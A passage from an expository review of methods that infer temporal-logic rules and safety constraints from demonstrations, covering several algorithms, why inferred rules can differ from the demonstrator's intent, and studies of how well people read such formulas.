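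- One subtask must not be done until another has been.

A formula joins any number of these clauses with "and". Shah and colleagues give each formula a prior probability, then update it using the demonstrations. An overseer therefore gets a ranked list of possible rules, with some indication of how certain the inference is.

They differ from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues mainly in needing no model of the world. They assume that each clause has an even chance of being true, instead of calculating how often random behaviour would satisfy the formula. Each extra clause then doubles the probability of a demonstration that satisfies the whole formula. This is easy to calculate and works in any setting, but a clause that almost any behaviour would satisfy raises the probability just as much as one that requires real effort.

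Shah and colleagues tested the method on 71 recordings of six people setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces. The true rules were to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, to place every piece the meal called for, and to put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. When the prior arranged the subtasks in separate chains, the true formula was always among the five most probable. When it arranged them in branching trees, the most probable formula after all 71 recordings still included an extra clause requiring the fork to go down before the spoon.

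Nobody had asked people to place the fork before the spoon, but they did so in all but four recordings. The clause requiring this order doubled the probability of each of the other 67, which evidently outweighed the penalty for the four exceptions. Shah and colleagues classify such extra clauses as harmless because they make the task stricter without causing incorrect behaviour. However, a robot following this clause might not place the spoon if it could not find the fork.

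The inferred rules also included habits in a harder test, which used 24 simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had marked as successes or failures on three objectives. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The inferred formula contained that limit, but it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and 75% of the enemy aircraft to be shot down, because both often happened in exercises that met the objective. The formulas still predicted the expert's verdicts better than neural networks did. On held-out exercises, the formulas had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.67 to 0.88, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the networks, which had learned to give the most common answer every time.

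### Inventing examples of what the demonstrator avoided

The learner can also narrow the search by considering what the demonstrator could have done instead. If a candidate formula is correct and the demonstrator is reasonably efficient, no other behaviour should satisfy the formula with much less effort. Any such behaviour that the learner finds probably breaks the true rule, so the learner can add it to the evidence as an example of failure.

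Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, use this idea to search without a grammar. Their candidates are finite automata, small state machines that read the colours the robot visits and end in either an accepting or a rejecting state. There are infinitely many of these. The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a small automaton that agrees with all the labelled examples so far. At the start there are none.
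2. Calculate how an agent with that task would probably behave, and find a point where the demonstration looks surprising.
3. Take a path that such an agent might have followed from that point, and reverse its label. If the automaton accepts the path, mark it as a failure.
4. Add this path to the examples and choose a new automaton.

In their grid, wind occasionally blows the robot off course. A demonstrator slips into the water, makes a detour to a drying mat and then heads for the charger. The detour would be unnecessary if the task were only to avoid lava and reach a charger. The algorithm therefore marks the direct route from the water to the charger as a failure, and one of the simplest automata that reject this route requires a visit to the mat.

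Given prior knowledge of the lava and the charger, the algorithm found a probable automaton from one unfinished demonstration in fewer than six rounds. Without that knowledge, it inferred from two complete demonstrations that lava meant permanent failure and that the robot had to dry off before charging. This run took 542 seconds and found more probable automata than listing automata in order of size, which took 617 seconds. The learned automata still differed from the true one in some of the sequences they accepted, but they led to practically the same behaviour in this grid within the 15 steps that the planner considered.

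In *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) apply the same reasoning to robots with continuous motion, extending their 2018 work on forbidden regions. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the formula and comes within a known percentage, δ, of the lowest possible cost. Their algorithm proposes the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations, then looks for a trajectory that satisfies it at a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. If it finds one, the formula must be wrong, so it treats the trajectory as an example of failure and proposes another formula. It stops when it can find no such trajectory.

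Suppose the algorithm proposes F yellow after seeing the four-move detour in the small grid, where the cost is the number of moves. If δ is 10%, any trajectory that satisfies the formula in fewer than 4/1.1 ≈ 3.6 moves refutes it, so the two-move lava route rules it out. If the demonstrator might take up to twice as many moves as necessary, δ is 100% and the limit is two moves. The lava route isn't below that limit, so the algorithm keeps F yellow and learns nothing about lava. Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ by having the demonstrator repeat the same task several times.

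Some formulas survive however efficient the demonstrator is. In one of their examples, the demonstrator visits region 1 and then region 2. "Visit either region" is refuted, because going to only one would be cheaper. But "visit both" and "visit region 1 before region 2" both remain if region 1 was on the way to region 2. A second demonstration, from a starting point closer to region 2, settles the question. (A learner that could ask the teacher questions might request exactly that demonstration.)

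Unlike the previous methods, Chou and colleagues' algorithm can also learn where each proposition is true. The designer specifies the number of regions and their shape, such as boxes. The shortest path that visits a required region will often only touch its edge, so the bends in the path reveal where the edges are. Under mild assumptions, the algorithm returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. Chou and colleagues report that it learned multi-stage tasks on a simulated quadrotor and on both simulated and real robot arms. One example task is to deliver soup in an open box, keeping the box level on the way, and then deliver a second item.

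### A game between formulas and policies

Chou and colleagues need a model of how the robot moves. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, replace it with trial and error. Their method adapts the game that Kim and colleagues used to learn neural costs, with a formula in place of the network. It has two alternating steps:

- A genetic algorithm looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many as possible of the previously trained policies' traces violate. It penalises long formulas.
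- Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to earn as much of the task reward as it can while satisfying that formula.

Each new policy is trained to find high-reward behaviour that the current formula allows, and the next formula must forbid that behaviour. The search uses no templates and builds propositions by comparing a measurement, such as the distance to a red region, with a learned threshold.

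Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, using 20 demonstrations for each of the two navigation tasks and 100 for each of the other two. In the first task, the agent had to avoid red throughout and avoid blue until it had reached green. The true rule required a distance of more than 0.2 from red, and one learned formula required 0.205. That formula had almost the same meaning as the true rule, except that it put the ban on red inside the "until" clause, so the ban would lapse if the agent started on green.

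The new method broke the true rule less often than five competing methods, but many of its violation rates were not low. In the training environments, its highest rate was 32.5%, on the first navigation task. In new environments, the competitors broke the rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one that often got stuck at the start of a wiping task. The new method broke the rule in 63.3% of runs on the hardest task, which was to slide a peg into a shallow hole while keeping it in contact with the hole and the gripper.

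Most of these violations may have come from policies that did not fully obey the formula they were trained on, rather than from errors in the formula. To check the formulas separately, Cho and colleagues took one example formula from each task and looked only at runs that obeyed it. Those runs broke the true rule 1.3% of the time on the first navigation task, 18.5% on the second, never on the wiping task and 11.2% on the peg task. Cho and colleagues also note that a single bad step counts as a violation, and that most violations on the peg task were slight.

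They then used the peg formula on a real robot arm. The demonstrations had used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and after about four hours of training per hole, the arm inserted the peg into holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. The formula therefore transferred to the 90-degree hole, where a policy that copied the demonstrated movements would probably have failed.

### Recordings with errors

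The formula search in that game discards any formula that even one demonstration violates, so a single faulty sensor reading could eliminate the correct rule. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (July 2026), Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes allow for such errors by assuming that at most k of the true-or-false values in each recording are wrong. For each recording, their program lists every trace that differs from it in at most k values. It then looks for the smallest formula that correctly classifies at least one trace from each list, allowing a certain share of failures. The program needs examples of bad behaviour as well as good.

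The lists grow quickly. A ten-step recording of two propositions has 21 possible versions if k is 1, and 6,196 if k is 4.

Fahim and colleagues generated traces from ten combinations of a known formula and a type of error, and compared their program with an existing one that assumes the traces are accurate. They conclude that their program's formulas are closer to the true ones, although none of the ten matches the true formula and they don't yet have a numerical measure of closeness.

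Four of the tests used an air-conditioning system with the rule "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". In three of the four, the program returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". This reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature. A system could satisfy it by never turning the air conditioning on. In another test, the true formula was G ¬x₀, "x₀ is never true", and the program returned ¬x₀, "x₀ is not true at the first step". If x₀ meant "on red", the inferred rule would allow the robot to enter the lava on its second step.

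The existing program did worse in that test, returning "x₀ is always true". A version that could use the same hints about which propositions mattered also returned ¬x₀, so some of the improvement came from the hints. Inference from unreliable recordings is still at an early stage, even for formulas of two or three symbols.

### What the designer supplies

All of these methods start with a good deal of information that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

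| Method | Propositions | Possible rules | Knowledge of the world | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | given | formulas starting with "always" | full model | none |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, grammar | given | 930 formulas | full model | the rest of the task |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, automata | given | finite automata | a planner for the world | the rest of the task, in one of two tests |
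| Shah and colleagues | given, and sorted by role | three templates | none | labels, if there are bad examples |
| Chou and colleagues | number and shape given, boundaries learned | any formula, shortest first | full model | the form of the cost, and δ |
| Cho and colleagues | measurements given, thresholds learned | any formula, with a penalty for length | a simulator to train in | the task reward |
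| Fahim and colleagues | given | any formula, smallest first | none | bad examples, k, and which propositions matter |

The evidence supports premise 3 for short formulas in small or simulated worlds, when someone has already chosen suitable propositions. The results depend heavily on that choice. In the drying example, the designer decided that the robot should be able to tell water and mats from other tiles, and left the algorithm to infer how they were related.

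If the designer had left out "brown", none of the 930 formulas could have expressed the drying rule. The search would still have returned the best-scoring remaining formula, with no warning that the right one was missing. A larger grammar would not have helped, because "brown" is a proposition. Learning thresholds and boundaries, as Cho et al. and Chou et al. do, requires less precision from the designer, but someone still has to decide which measurements the robot takes and how many regions there are.

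## Whether the inferred rule is the one the demonstrator meant

Premise 4 is that the inferred formula is the one the demonstrator had in mind. Checking it against the demonstrations can't establish this, even if the formula is short and fits them all, because many other formulas fit them too. Those formulas usually give different answers only in situations the demonstrations did not include, where an overseer most needs the rule to be right.

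### Five explanations for the same speed

Suppose recordings show a delivery van passing a school every weekday morning, never faster than 40 kilometres per hour. At least five things could explain this.

| Explanation | Example | What would change the van's speed |
|---|---|---|
| A rule the driver follows | The driver keeps to a posted limit of 40. | The council raises the limit. |
| A consequence of a rule | The driver insists on being able to stop within 12 metres. With this van's brakes, that means about 40. | Better brakes, or ice on the road |
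| A physical limit | The road is steep and the loaded van can't go any faster. | A lighter load |
| A habit | The driver spent years following a bus along this road at 40. | A passenger in a hurry |
| The purpose behind a rule | The driver wants to avoid hitting a child, and 40 seems slow enough on a normal morning. | An empty street in the holidays, or a child at the kerb |

"Never exceed 40 outside the school" describes the recordings correctly under all five explanations, but it is the rule the driver meant only if the driver was keeping to the posted limit. If the driver was thinking about stopping distance, the rule would let a self-driving van go too fast on ice. If the driver's van was struggling uphill, there was no rule to infer. More recordings of ordinary mornings would not show which explanation is right, since all five predict the same speed then.

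### Rules that nobody was tempted to break

Demonstrations provide evidence of a rule only where following it means giving up some reward. A driver who never gets stuck behind a slow lorry has no reason to cross the centre line, so recordings of that driver contain no evidence of a ban on crossing it. Scobee and Sastry's search missed a forbidden diagonal move for the same reason.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for when an action the demonstrator never took must carry an extra cost. It must if it would have earned more reward than what the demonstrator did. They assign no extra cost to the other untaken actions, because they want the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the behaviour. For a hard constraint, the list of forbidden actions is unique only because of this preference.

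In the lava grid, stepping from the start into the lava would gain 1.71, so these conditions forbid that step. From the drying mat, however, the robot can reach the charger in two moves through either the lava or the plain tile. Going through the lava gains nothing over going through the tile, so the conditions allow the robot to walk into the lava from the mat.

The demonstrator may have chosen the plain tile over the lava because of a rule, or out of habit, as someone might always take the same one of two equally long routes home. Yue, Li and Liu are not quite consistent about such ties, since their informal explanation treats the untaken route as forbidden while their formal conditions allow it.

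Rules about features suffer less from this problem. If the only candidates are colours, Scobee and Sastry's search can ban red everywhere, including next to the mat, after the demonstrator avoids a single step into the lava that would have helped. Designers can also collect demonstrations of other tasks in which the forbidden action would be useful. If the agent will only do the demonstrated task, a missing ban may not matter, because the agent has no more to gain from breaking the rule than the demonstrator did. But it can still matter when two routes are equally good, as they are from the mat, because the agent might take the one that breaks the rule.

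### A preference for the tightest rule

Most methods err in the other direction by choosing the strictest rule that fits, because demonstrations are less likely to satisfy a strict rule by chance (3,125 times less likely in the comparison of a 10% rule with a 50% rule).

In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues repeatedly train a policy and then raise that policy's cost, until every policy except the demonstrator's exceeds the cost limit. They prove that an exact version of this process ends with a policy that produces the same traces as the demonstrator. They do not prove that the learned cost matches the demonstrator's constraint, and they acknowledge that it may not.

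Their experiments show that two methods can match the demonstrator's behaviour equally well but differ in how accurately they recover the rule. In one 7-by-7 grid, their method and a competitor based on imitation reproduced the demonstrator's movements about equally well, with average dissimilarity scores of 1.26 and 1.29, though their own score varied widely over five runs. But the mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.04 for their method and 0.25 for the competitor. Outside a simulation, a designer would not have the true constraint to compare with, so the two methods would have looked equally good.

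A strict rule can be a sensible precaution, since a robot that avoids a few safe places usually does little harm. But a strict rule isn't always safe. A car that obeyed Baert and colleagues' motorway formula could not have slowed down for a traffic jam.

### Missing propositions and wrong assumptions

If the true rule needs a proposition that the candidate set lacks, the search returns a substitute rule. Suppose the van's driver slows down when children are near the road, but the recordings contain only the time and the van's position. The best available formula might be "between eight and nine on weekdays, stay below 40 on this street". It fits every recording, but it would slow the van during the school holidays and let it speed past children at a summer fair. Adding propositions makes a substitute less likely, but it also gives the search more ways to fit the recordings by accident. It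 is better to test the formula on recordings from another school with different hours, where the substitute would probably fail.

A wrong assumption about the reward has a similar effect. If the designer assumes that drivers care only about time, a driver who takes a slower coast road for the view seems to be obeying a ban on the road through town. Gaurav and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and constraints produce the same traces, so they take the reward as given.

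Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer both preferences and constraints. They assume that demonstrators fall into groups with different preferences but all obey the same hard constraints. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates which group each trace came from, fits a reward to each group, and adds a forbidden state if doing so makes the whole set of traces sufficiently more likely.

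The test used a 6-by-6 grid with ten traces from a simulated demonstrator who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks. Neither could enter water. The algorithm correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also banned several ordinary tiles that neither demonstrator had visited. Even without those errors, varied demonstrators help distinguish rules from preferences only when their preferences differ. If the grass-lover and the rock-lover both hated getting wet, their traces would look the same as if water were forbidden.

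A learner can also mistake a physical limit for a rule if its model of the world is wrong. If the model allows the loaded van to climb the hill at 60, the learner will look for a rule to explain why the driver never does. This risk grows when the learner has to estimate how the world works. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), for example, uses a learned model of the local dynamics. Like Chou and colleagues' search, the method treats alternatives with a higher reward as evidence of what is forbidden, but an alternative is evidence of a rule only if the demonstrator could have taken it.

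### Demonstrators who make mistakes or disagree

Gaurav and colleagues expect that if the demonstrator performs poorly, their method will learn a different constraint, one that makes this performance optimal. For example, if a driver missed the correct turn by mistake, the method would learn a constraint against taking it. In their tests, a little randomness in the demonstrations improved the learned constraint, but too much made it worse.

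People sometimes break a rule on purpose. To imitate such trade-offs, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia et al., 2021) combines learned penalties with a psychological model in which people consider one aspect of a choice at a time and their attention shifts at random. A student choosing lunch might think about taste 55% of the time and health 45% of the time, and so pick different dishes on different days. Under this model, one person's demonstrations can conflict even though their values haven't changed. The penalty in the paper's test grids was always 50, while reaching the goal earned 10, so the tests show little about how well the method would learn real exceptions.

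Disagreement between demonstrators is harder to resolve. If one driver never passes the school above 40 and another exceeds 40 there only at night, the pooled recordings fit only the night driver's more permissive rule. A method that tolerates some violations might return the stricter rule instead. Neither rule is what both drivers meant, so someone has to choose which one the agent should follow.

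### An obstacle and the states that lead to it

Even with unlimited data from perfect demonstrators and a known reward, a learner can't distinguish an obstacle from the states in which hitting it has become inevitable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, and the driver who insists on a short stopping distance illustrates it.

The failure set contains the states in which the car has already crashed. The doomed set, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube, contains every state from which the car will crash whatever the driver does. The failure set lies inside the doomed set, since a car that has crashed can no longer avoid crashing. Two drivers in identical cars might be given different constraints, one to avoid the failure set and the other to avoid the whole doomed set.

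1. A driver who never enters the failure set never enters the doomed set, because any car in the doomed set goes on to crash.
2. A driver who never enters the doomed set never enters the failure set, because the failure set is part of it.
3. The two bans therefore allow exactly the same policies, so the best allowed policies are also the same, whatever reward the drivers want to maximise.

Because this holds for every reward, demonstrations of more tasks in the same car can't show which ban the driver has in mind. Qadri and colleagues also allow for disturbances such as wind, and count a state as doomed if the worst disturbance would force a crash from it. The argument then applies to drivers who guard against the worst case, but a driver who relies on luck might enter the doomed set and survive.

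Both bans explain the demonstrations, but a method that prefers strict rules will return the larger one. Qadri and colleagues prove this for an idealised version of the three-loop method of Kim and colleagues. The idealised version starts with no constraint and trains a policy random enough to visit every state. It then compares how often this policy and the demonstrator visit each state, and gives an infinite cost to the states that the demonstrator never visits. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the doomed set at least some of the time, the states with infinite cost are exactly the doomed set. Real demonstrators visit far fewer states, so the inferred set may also include safe states that nobody visited.

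A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s, an older car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres, and a newer car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 20. A rule learned from the older car would forbid driving at 20 m/s within 40 metres of a wall. The newer car would break this rule by driving at that speed 30 metres from the wall, even though it could stop with 10 metres to spare.

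In the other direction, a rule learned from the newer car allows the older one to be 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, where it can no longer stop in time. An agent that plans ahead would avoid this position, because it could work out that even with full braking the older car would still be moving at about 14 m/s when it was 10 metres from the wall, and would break the rule immediately afterwards. An agent that checks only its current state against the rule would not detect the problem until it was too late to stop.

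Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. The agile version could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. They trained a demonstrator for each car on about 200 pairs of starting points and goals, applied Kim and colleagues' method to each set of demonstrations, and calculated the true doomed sets with a separate solver. The inferred constraints resembled the doomed sets. For the agile car, the doomed set was almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest this is why earlier work, which often used agile robots, gave the impression that such methods recover the obstacle itself. They attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations covered poorly.

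They did not train new policies under a rule learned from a different car, but they work out the consequences from how the doomed sets nest:

- A rule from a car agile enough to escape from any position is just the obstacle. Any other car can use it, provided that it plans ahead.
- A rule from a less agile car makes a more agile car too cautious.
- A rule from a moderately agile car can make an even less agile car too cautious. That car has to leave enough room to avoid the other car's doomed set, when avoiding the obstacle would be enough.

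In the worst case, the borrowed rule leaves no route. An overseer would also have trouble correcting it, because it combines a fact about the road with a fact about the car. If a mechanic replaces the brakes, the overseer cannot tell from the rule which part to change.

### Demonstrations from other tasks and other vehicles

Using demonstrations of many tasks reduced the number of false walls inferred in Kim and colleagues' maze. It can also reveal rules that a single task gave demonstrators no reason to break. Distinguishing an obstacle from its doomed set, the states from which a vehicle can't avoid hitting it, also requires demonstrations from different vehicles. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate rule from each vehicle and forbidding only the states that every rule forbids.

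For the older and newer cars, the combined rule still forbids driving at 20 m/s within 20 metres of the wall. This is the newer car's rule, so the method gets only as close to the true obstacle as the best brakes allow. The method can also drop a real prohibition if even one of the learned rules lacks it. For example, if the newer car's drivers never met a slow lorry, their rule might not forbid crossing the centre line, and the combined rule would not forbid it either.

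Changing the conditions also helps distinguish between explanations for the delivery van's speed. On ice, where the van might brake at only 1 m/s², a driver who insists on stopping within 12 metres has to slow to about 18 kilometres per hour, while one who is only keeping to the posted limit might still drive at 40. But slowing down would not show whether the driver is following a rule about stopping distance or is concerned for the children.

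The theory is more developed for rewards than for formal constraints. An inferred reward can contain shaping terms that cancel out in the environment where it was learned, but not in one where the same actions lead to different outcomes. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity in the inferred reward.

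They contribute a way to choose the worlds. The learner first requests demonstrations in each available world in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it chooses the world where the best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward still uncertain. In their experiments, this produced equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's degree of randomness is known, although a wrong value for the randomness adds only a proportionate error. Their guarantee covers rewards but not hard constraints.

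### Staying within what demonstrators have done

An agent might still be able to obey a rule that the demonstrations can't identify. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) restricts the agent to behaviour that must be safe if the demonstrations were safe. The demonstrators may have different goals, and the learner doesn't need to know them.

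They describe each demonstrator by the average amount of each feature, such as speed or hard braking, over a trip, with later amounts discounted. They assume each unknown constraint limits some weighted sum of these averages. Suppose one safe driver averages two lane changes and one hard stop per trip, and another averages no lane changes and three hard stops. An agent that averages one lane change and two hard stops is halfway between them. Any weighted sum for the agent is also halfway between the drivers' sums, so if both drivers are within a limit, the agent is too. With more drivers, the agent may choose any weighted average of their behaviour.

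The method rejects an agent that averages no lane changes and one hard stop. It cannot assume this agent is safer than both drivers, because it has no information that hard stops are bad, and a driver who makes few of them may be failing to stop for pedestrians. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set of policies larger than the one the method accepts would be guaranteed safe. For any policy outside that set, some combination of rewards and constraints exists under which the demonstrators behaved perfectly but the policy violates a constraint.

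A penalty shared across tasks can't always replace the constraint, even when the rewards are known. When the robot in the lava grid may cross on one trip in twenty, only a penalty of 1.71 fits that behaviour. If the charger is worth 20 instead of 10, the penalty has to be 3.42, so no single penalty fits demonstrations of both tasks.

In 10-by-10 grids with random goals and limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells, the method always returned safe policies. This held even with new goals, and when the agent moved from a world with 20% random moves to one with none. Policies from three methods based on inferred rewards broke the limits. In a simulated driving task, the agent learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then had to go straight on. It drove safely, but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. When the planner couldn't find a policy inside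 the safe set, the car waited at the junction instead. Agents with inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

This approach works well when the rewards are unknown or nobody was tempted to break a rule, because the agent never goes beyond what the demonstrators' behaviour supports. Its guarantee holds only if every demonstration is safe and the features cover everything that matters. Suppose one driver passes a parked car on the left and another passes it on the right, and the only feature is average position across the road. Driving straight into the parked car gives the same average as a mixture of the two drivers, so the method would allow it.

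The inferred limits mark the boundary of what the demonstrators did, including their habits, and are not meant to be the demonstrators' rules. There may be many more of these limits than real constraints. An overseer gets some assurance about the agent's behaviour but learns little about what anyone intended.

### Questions that separate candidate formulas

A learner that can ask questions does not have to wait for a revealing demonstration. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a learner that shows a teacher one trace at a time and asks whether it is acceptable. It keeps a list of every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far, and repeats these steps:

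1. Take the current best formula and a rival from the list.
2. Look for a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects. If there isn't one, the formulas are equivalent, so drop the rival.
3. Ask the teacher about the trace. Whatever the answer, it rules out one of the two formulas.
4. Delete every other formula that disagrees with the answer.

In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. A simpler formula requires only that a delivery occur at some point after each pickup. A trace with two pickups and then one delivery satisfies the simpler formula but violates the intended rule. The teacher rejects this trace, which eliminates the simpler formula.

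In the lava grid, the learner could distinguish "never touch red" from "never enter the top middle tile" by showing the teacher a path through that tile on a map where the lava is somewhere else, and asking whether the path is acceptable. For the van, it could ask whether passing the school at 60 on a Sunday would be acceptable. The learner can use such questions to find rules that nobody was tempted to break and to identify rules that are too strict. The teacher can also accept behaviour that the demonstrator avoided only out of habit. This method requires no assumption about the reward.

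Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 formulas, with a program as the teacher. The learner identified all of them after ten initial traces and an average of 6.2 questions when it could ask about any sequence of events, or 2.5 when it could ask only about sequences possible in a given environment. Some searches involved up to 5.1 million candidate formulas.

The learner was much less reliable when it compared its best formula with only three rivals before stopping. Depending on how it ranked the rivals, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 runs when traces could be chosen freely, and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments. Sixty random tests caught only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas in the environments, and 300 tests caught 21. Those that escaped detection disagreed with the true formula on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs. An overseer who checked such a formula against ordinary runs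 would probably approve it, even though it might be wrong in exactly the rare cases the rule was meant for.

Some differences between rules never show up in a given environment. In a simulated taxi, "complete the delivery" and "pick up the passenger, then complete the delivery" accept the same possible traces, because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. The learner therefore treats the two formulas as equivalent and can't tell which one the teacher meant. The difference would matter if a bug in the simulator allowed deliveries without a passenger.

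The teacher in these tests never made a mistake, and the learner knew the size of the true formula to within one symbol. For a seven-symbol formula, allowing one more symbol raised the run time from about 9 seconds to 70 and the memory use to about 3.5 gigabytes, so the method is limited to short formulas for now. The method also can't supply a missing proposition, so the learner can't ask about Sundays if "Sunday" isn't among the propositions it was given.

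### Keeping several hypotheses

When nobody is available to answer questions, an agent can act on all the rules that still fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do this for rewards in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each possible decision, they calculate the loss under every reward that fits the feedback, then choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss.

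The same calculation works for rules if someone assigns a number to the harm of breaking them. Suppose the recordings fit both "never use the bus lane" and "don't use the bus lane at rush hour". At midday, using the lane would save five minutes if it is allowed, and would do harm equivalent to an hour's delay if it is not. The worst-case loss is an hour for using the lane and five minutes for staying out, so the agent stays out.

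Lazzati and Metelli treat the remaining worst-case loss as a measure of how uninformative the feedback is. In the example, that loss is five minutes, which might be too small to justify another question. If the loss were instead a chance of hitting someone, the designer should collect more evidence before using the agent. Designers can therefore use this measure to tell when ambiguity about the rule matters.

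Worst-case reasoning only protects against the listed hypotheses, and the true rule isn't among them if it needs a proposition that nobody included. The result is also harder to review, because an overseer has to read several rules and understand the method for choosing between them. Lazzati and Metelli show that when the output has to be a single reward, the safest compromise may not fit the feedback at all, so someone who read it as the demonstrator's intention would be misled.

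### Demonstrators who mean to teach

Most of these methods assume that demonstrators are just trying to complete a task, but someone who wants to teach a rule may behave differently. Suppose a driver can take a fast, a medium or a slow road, and always takes the medium one. As with Scobee and Sastry's three routes, this is evidence that the fast road is banned, but hardly any evidence about whether the slow one is.

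A driver who wanted to teach the learner that the slow road is allowed would have taken it at least once. If the teacher demonstrates only the medium road, the learner can reasonably conclude that the other two roads are forbidden. A deliberate teacher can therefore reveal rules that would not otherwise affect the demonstrations, and with such a teacher the learner is justified in preferring the tightest rule.

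To infer the intended rule, the learner must correctly judge whether the demonstrator is teaching or just driving. If it mistakes ordinary driving for teaching, it will treat every road the driver didn't use as forbidden. When a teacher takes only the slow road on one trip to show that it is allowed, a learner that sees this as ordinary driving may conclude that both faster roads are forbidden. Recordings made for other reasons, such as motorway traffic data, should not be treated as teaching. Even a deliberate teacher has to guess which misunderstandings are likely, and may not think to demonstrate the slow road.

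### Recovering the purpose

The van's driver might pass the school at 60 on a Sunday, 40 on a school morning and 15 when a ball rolls into the road. Given suitable propositions, a learner could cover all these cases in a longer formula. A person reading it might guess that the driver was trying to protect children. The guess could well be right, but the recordings can't confirm it, because the formula's list of exceptions and the guessed purpose both fit every recorded case. They would lead to different speeds only in new cases, such as when the ball rolls into the road on a Sunday.

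Demonstrations on ice and with different brakes can move the inferred rule from a particular speed limit towards "never hit a child", the failure that the driver's speed was meant to avoid. That rule is closer to the driver's purpose and would apply to more vehicles. But the driving doesn't show whether the driver also cares about frightening children, or cares mainly about not losing a licence.

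The simplest remedy is to ask the driver, and Roy and Huang's learner does something similar with questions about which event is missing or out of order. It turns the answer into a formula that narrows the search, and correct answers reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. When the learner used wrong answers to exclude formulas, it identified the right formula in only 54% to 74% of runs. Roy and Huang assumed that the translation from words into logic was available and did not test it. The driver's account of the purpose could also be wrong or be mistranslated into logic. Premise 5 covers whether a person could spot the error by reading the resulting formula.

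## Whether people can read and check the formulas

Premise 5 is that people can read the formula correctly. If they can, an overseer has a chance of catching a rule that fits the demonstrations but isn't what the demonstrator meant. Reading a formula involves several skills:

- recognising the symbols, such as knowing that G means "always"
- translating the formula into ordinary language
- judging whether one particular trace satisfies it
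- foreseeing every kind of behaviour that it permits.

Validation depends on foresight, because a rule is wrong if it permits even one trace that the overseer would find unacceptable. Suppose the robot in the lava grid has to reach the charger without touching lava, and an algorithm infers this formula, with time intervals in the style of STL:

G[0,2] ¬red ∧ F[0,6] yellow.

The formula requires the robot to stay off red for the first two moves and reach yellow within six. The four-move detour satisfies the formula and avoids the lava. The robot could also satisfy it by stepping into the water, stepping back to the start and then crossing the lava to reach the charger on its fourth move, because the ban on red ends after the second move. An overseer could know every symbol, translate the formula correctly, judge the detour correctly and still approve a rule that lets the robot into the lava.

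### Translating formulas and judging traces

Studies of Z, an older language for specifying software, had already found that people recognise symbols more reliably than they interpret them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) summarise two lines of this work in *STL*. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer found that students on a specification course recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday shortcuts, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world. This is a concern for inferred rules, which use familiar propositions such as "wet" to be easier to read.

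For LTL, the most detailed evidence comes from Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022). Two of them had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team first had 90 students write questions for one another, to find out where people went wrong. They then gave the most revealing questions to 57 other students and 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and asked 11 more students to explain their answers aloud. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later put similar questions to 24 people, most of them attending a research symposium on temporal logic.

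| Share of answers that were wrong | 57 students | 29 researchers | 24 symposium respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a trace satisfies a formula | at least 12% | at least 3% | 8% |
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| Writing a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 34% |

(The "at least" figures count only answers that showed a recognisable misconception.)

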